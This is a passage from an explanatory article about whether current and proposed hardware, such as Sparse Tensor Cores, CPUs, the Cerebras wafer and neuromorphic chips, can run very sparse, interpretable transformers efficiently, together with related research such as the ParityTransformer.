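of the multiplications, which makes training only twice as fast. Faster schedules, which remove most of the weights within the first few steps, reached a similar final loss in some experiments, so this part of the cost may be avoidable.

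Gao and colleagues didn't use sparse kernels for training, because rebuilding their code around them would have slowed the research. They also attribute some of the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead to dead neurons and an inefficient search for which weights to keep, so the overhead reflects their software and training method as well as the chip. Running a finished model involves no weight gradients, Adam averages or dense early phase, so a chip that skips zeros could help much more with that than with training.

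### 2:4 sparsity in practice

NVIDIA's Sparse Tensor Cores store two of every four adjacent weights, with a 2-bit index for each, and use the indices to pick out the matching activations. This halves the number of multiplications, so the speedup can't be more than twofold.

Very sparse models fit the pattern almost automatically. If 0.1% of weights are nonzero and they fall at random, only about four groups in a billion contain more than two nonzero weights. But the chip can reduce the work by only a factor of two, out of a possible thousand, and Gao and colleagues generally got less than that when they tried it.

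An ordinary model must lose half its weights to fit the 2:4 pattern. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compared this with using fewer bits per weight. With 8-bit values, 2:4 takes 5 bits per original weight, because each group of four stores two values and two indices, or 20 bits. Five-bit integers take the same space and keep every weight. On normally distributed numbers, the relative error was 36.4% for 2:4 and 5.5% for the integers. 16-bit weights in the 2:4 pattern also ran slower than dense FP8 on all three GPUs that Qin tested.

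The 2:4 pattern helps once the chip has no lower-precision format to switch to. Adding it to FP8 made linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. On an H100, a 2:4 version of Llama-3.1-8B processed prompts 27% faster than the dense FP8 model. It did about as well on grade-school mathematics, but only after other researchers had retrained it on 13 billion tokens. *SlideSparse* (2026) reports that Qwen3 scored 54.0% on reasoning tasks when dense, 51.6% with six of every eight weights kept, and 15.3% with 2:4. Its method runs the six-of-eight pattern on the same hardware, up to 1.33 times as fast as a dense model.

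Few people use 2:4, so the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, removed support for it in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also require a different pattern for four-bit numbers, one that keeps two of the four adjacent pairs in each group of eight. Qin found that converting a model retrained for 2:4 to this pattern destroyed the model.

### Blocks and experts

If the zeros come in whole blocks, a kernel can skip those blocks and run the rest as dense tiles. A 16 by 16 block needs only one index for 256 weights. Mixture-of-experts models do the same on a larger scale, with one number to identify each chosen expert. The speedup depends on how many tokens share an expert, because the chip has to load the expert's weights whether one token uses them or a thousand do. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026)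 points out that this is a poor match for interpretability, where one expects a long tail of features that may fire only once in a batch.

Blocks would also make it less useful to keep a concept in a single channel, which normally saves connections. With 16 by 16 blocks, a neuron that reads one channel can read the 15 others in the same block without needing more blocks, so training would do little to stop a concept from spreading over all 16. The models might run faster but be much less interpretable.

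### Kernels for scattered zeros

Engineers have worked on skipping scattered zeros mainly to speed up pruned language models, which can usually have only about 50% of their weights set to zero before they lose too much accuracy. At that level, a standard list of the nonzero weights' positions can take as much memory as the weights themselves.

*Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for the H100 that puts as many weights as possible into 2:4 groups. About 18% of the nonzero weights don't fit, so the kernel moves most of them into empty slots in other groups and records the moves, mostly as 4-bit distances. The CUDA cores handle the remaining weights, which make up less than 1%. The paper reports that this is the first kernel to beat dense multiplication at 50% zeros on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

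The kernel is faster than dense multiplication only when the model generates text for a small batch of users. The chip then spends most of its time loading weights, so loading fewer of them saves time even if the arithmetic is less efficient. When the model reads a long prompt, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the kernel is slower than dense multiplication. The same is true in training, which processes many tokens at once. Packing the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model also took 41 seconds. This delay hardly matters if the weights are packed once before deployment, but in weight-sparse training the set of nonzero weights can change at every step, and each change would require repacking.

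Other kernels load packed weights and then rebuild dense tiles on the chip. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) traces this approach to a program called Flash-LLM. It reduces memory traffic, but the Tensor Cores still multiply by every zero.

### Processors that handle single weights

CPUs don't depend on large tiles, so they can benefit more easily from scattered zeros. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) measured this for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) compared CPUs with an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, on a small speech-recognition network with a twentieth of the usual weights.

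The company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory. A core can start work when data reach it, and *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this lets the cores compute only on nonzero values. Shah, Di and Becchi (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, tested the current version independently of the company.

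| Hardware | Zeros | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, Llama-2 7B | 70% | 2.5 times the dense model on the same CPU |
| CPU, Llama-2 7B | 90% | about 4 times the dense model on the same CPU |
| CPU, speech network | 95% | 2 to 3 times the dense network with the best software |
| FPGA, speech network | 95% | over 10 times the sparse network on a CPU |
| Cerebras CS-3, random matrices | 90% | up to 100 times a CPU on the same sparse matrix |
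| Cerebras CS-3, random matrices | above 99% | close to the CPU, sometimes slower |

The last row is the most relevant to weight-sparse transformers, and its result is discouraging. Shah and colleagues found that with so few nonzero values, the cores had too little computation to do, and moving data on and off the wafer took up much of the time. Each 32-bit value was sent with a 32-bit index. They also padded the data to feed many rows of cores at once, and at 99.99% zeros the padded data took 20 to 80 times as much space as a standard compressed format.

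However, their kernel sent the sparse matrix from a host computer to the wafer for every multiplication. Gao and colleagues could train models with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Stored with their indices, those weights would take up a few hundred megabytes, so they could stay in the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory. No one seems to have timed such a model on the wafer.

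In *SPDF* (Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Cerebras trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters while keeping 75% of the weights, scattered through the model, fixed at zero. This reduced the total arithmetic by a factor of 2.5 rather than four, because attention and the vocabulary tables, about 20% of the arithmetic, stayed dense. With those parts still dense, 99.9% zeros would reduce it by a factor of only about five. These figures are reductions in the number of operations, not in running time.

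Neuromorphic chips copy the brain more directly, for example by keeping memory and arithmetic in the same place. *Rethink Sparsity from the bottom*, a post by the designers of one such device, describes a cell with two transistors. One stores a weight and the other records whether training has pruned it, so the chip needs no separate index to run the network. The team built an array that holds about 1,000 weights and trained it to classify handwritten letters, reaching 98.4% accuracy with 75% of the weights at zero. They also report tenfold savings in energy and time for a larger network, but only in simulation. Every pruned weight still occupies a cell, so at 99.9% zeros almost the whole chip would be unused.

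### Does wiring rule out fast sparse chips?

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip can make weight-sparse models as efficient as dense ones. In a dense design, multipliers sit in a grid and pass numbers to their neighbours over short, fixed wires. When the nonzero weights are scattered, any entry of a matrix may have to reach any multiplier. The connections this requires take up space that could have held more multipliers, so a sparse design will always do less arithmetic per unit of area.

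This is hard to dispute as a claim about exact parity, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is. *Sparsity-Aware Hardware* (Shi, Kneip and colleagues, 2025) reports that two research accelerators, SCNN and SIGMA, each used over 30% of their area for scheduling data. It also reports that skipping individual zeros starts to help at around 40% zeros when arithmetic is the bottleneck. A chip that matches a dense chip's speed at that point performs multiplications at about 60% of the dense chip's rate. On an H100, by contrast, the units that can handle scattered weights have 6% of the Tensor Cores' throughput.

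The 60% figure probably wouldn't hold at 99.9% zeros. The accelerators are small, SCNN was built for image networks with far fewer zeros, and the wiring grows faster than the number of multipliers it serves. Very sparse matrices also make it harder to keep every multiplier busy, as the CS-3 results show. If the figure did hold, such an accelerator would run a weight-sparse model about 600 times as fast as a dense chip of the same size.

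Cerebras's figures look like stronger evidence against the argument, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the wafer's published peak is for sparse arithmetic and that Cerebras has disclosed no dense equivalent. That peak is 125,000 trillion operations per second over 46,225 square millimetres, or 2.7 trillion per square millimetre, compared with 1.2 trillion for the 814-square-millimetre H100. If more than about 55% of the wafer's operations are skipped zeros, the H100 does more real arithmetic per square millimetre.

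The wiring argument matters less when memory is the bottleneck, as in Lu and colleagues' text-generation tests. A sparse model's main handicap is then its indices. If a small fraction p of weights are nonzero and their positions are random, recording each position takes at least about

log₂(1/p) + 1.44

bits. At one in 1,000 this is 11.4 bits, so a 16-bit weight takes 27.4 bits in total, or 1.7 times as much as in a dense matrix. On an ideal chip, a sparse model would therefore generate text at nearly 60% of the speed of a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights.

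In both estimates, the unavoidable penalty is closer to twofold than to a hundredfold. Neither estimate covers how many nonzero weights a sparse model needs to match a dense one, a number that chip design can't change.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named the general problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when people began to train them on GPUs, chips designed for graphics. Hooker warned that increasingly specialised chips would make it more expensive to try ideas that don't fit them, and mentioned unstructured pruning as a technique that ran poorly on existing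 hardware.

Weight-sparse transformers fit this description in part. They incur a sixteenfold penalty for not using the Tensor Cores, and NVIDIA chose that ratio for its customers' dense workloads. vLLM dropped support for 2:4 sparsity, which shows that even sparsity with dedicated hardware can lose software support if too few people use it. But a different chip would not remove the overhead of indices or the dense weight gradients in the present training method.

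Weight-sparse models also differ from the ideas Hooker was mainly concerned with, which lost out but might have worked better on other hardware. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to outperform dense ones on any chip. The advantage of these models is that people can read them. Speed and accuracy benchmarks don't measure that, so chip designers have little commercial reason to support them.

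### A chip for readable models

To run weight-sparse models efficiently, a chip would have to work well when 99 to 99.9% of weights are zero, whereas most sparse hardware targets 50 to 90%. It would need to store weights and their indices close to the multipliers and allow zeros in any position, since blocks or other fixed patterns could undo the pressure to represent concepts in single channels.

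To support training, the chip would also have to select the largest weights quickly, change connections without repacking the whole matrix, and compute weight gradients only where they are needed. Shah and colleagues wrote a kernel for this last kind of operation. It multiplies two dense matrices but computes only chosen entries of the result, and it ran up to 20 times as fast as a CPU at 90% zeros. However, their test added up only two products per entry, whereas a weight gradient adds up one for every token in the batch.

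Nobody appears to have proposed or built a chip for interpretability. The closest designs have other aims. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning* describes Coruscant, a proposed extension of Sparse Tensor Cores to handle scattered zeros, intended to make inference with pruned models more efficient. In January 2026 OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues trained their models, agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, mainly to get fast responses from reasoning models.

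Mack and colleagues instead designed an interpretable model to suit existing GPUs. Before each feed-forward layer, their ParityTransformer rewrites the residual stream as a few active features from a large dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder does, except that the later computation uses only those features. Loading a large dictionary from memory would be slow, so the chip calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number. Each coordinate of the direction depends on a particular subset of the number's binary digits. It is +1/√d if that subset contains an even number of ones and −1/√d if it contains an odd number, where d is the number of channels. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and last digits is positive, and one that depends only on the last digit is negative. With a suitable choice of subsets, any two directions are nearly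 perpendicular.

The model finds its active features by searching a hierarchy, scoring the candidates at each level with dense multiplications that run well on Tensor Cores. In several interpretability tests, it matched or beat a dense model with an SAE added afterwards.

Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar ability. Most of the difference comes from needing more training data, rather than from slow hardware. The ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that the dense model reached with 3 billion, which is 6.7 times as many. The extra cost per token accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.2 to 2.1.

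Its features also relate to the axes differently from those of the weight-sparse models. The first d directions in the dictionary are the residual channels. The other directions, which make up most of the dictionary, spread evenly over all the channels, so they are about as far from axis-aligned as a direction can be. In this case, a design that suits the GPU has still produced readable features.
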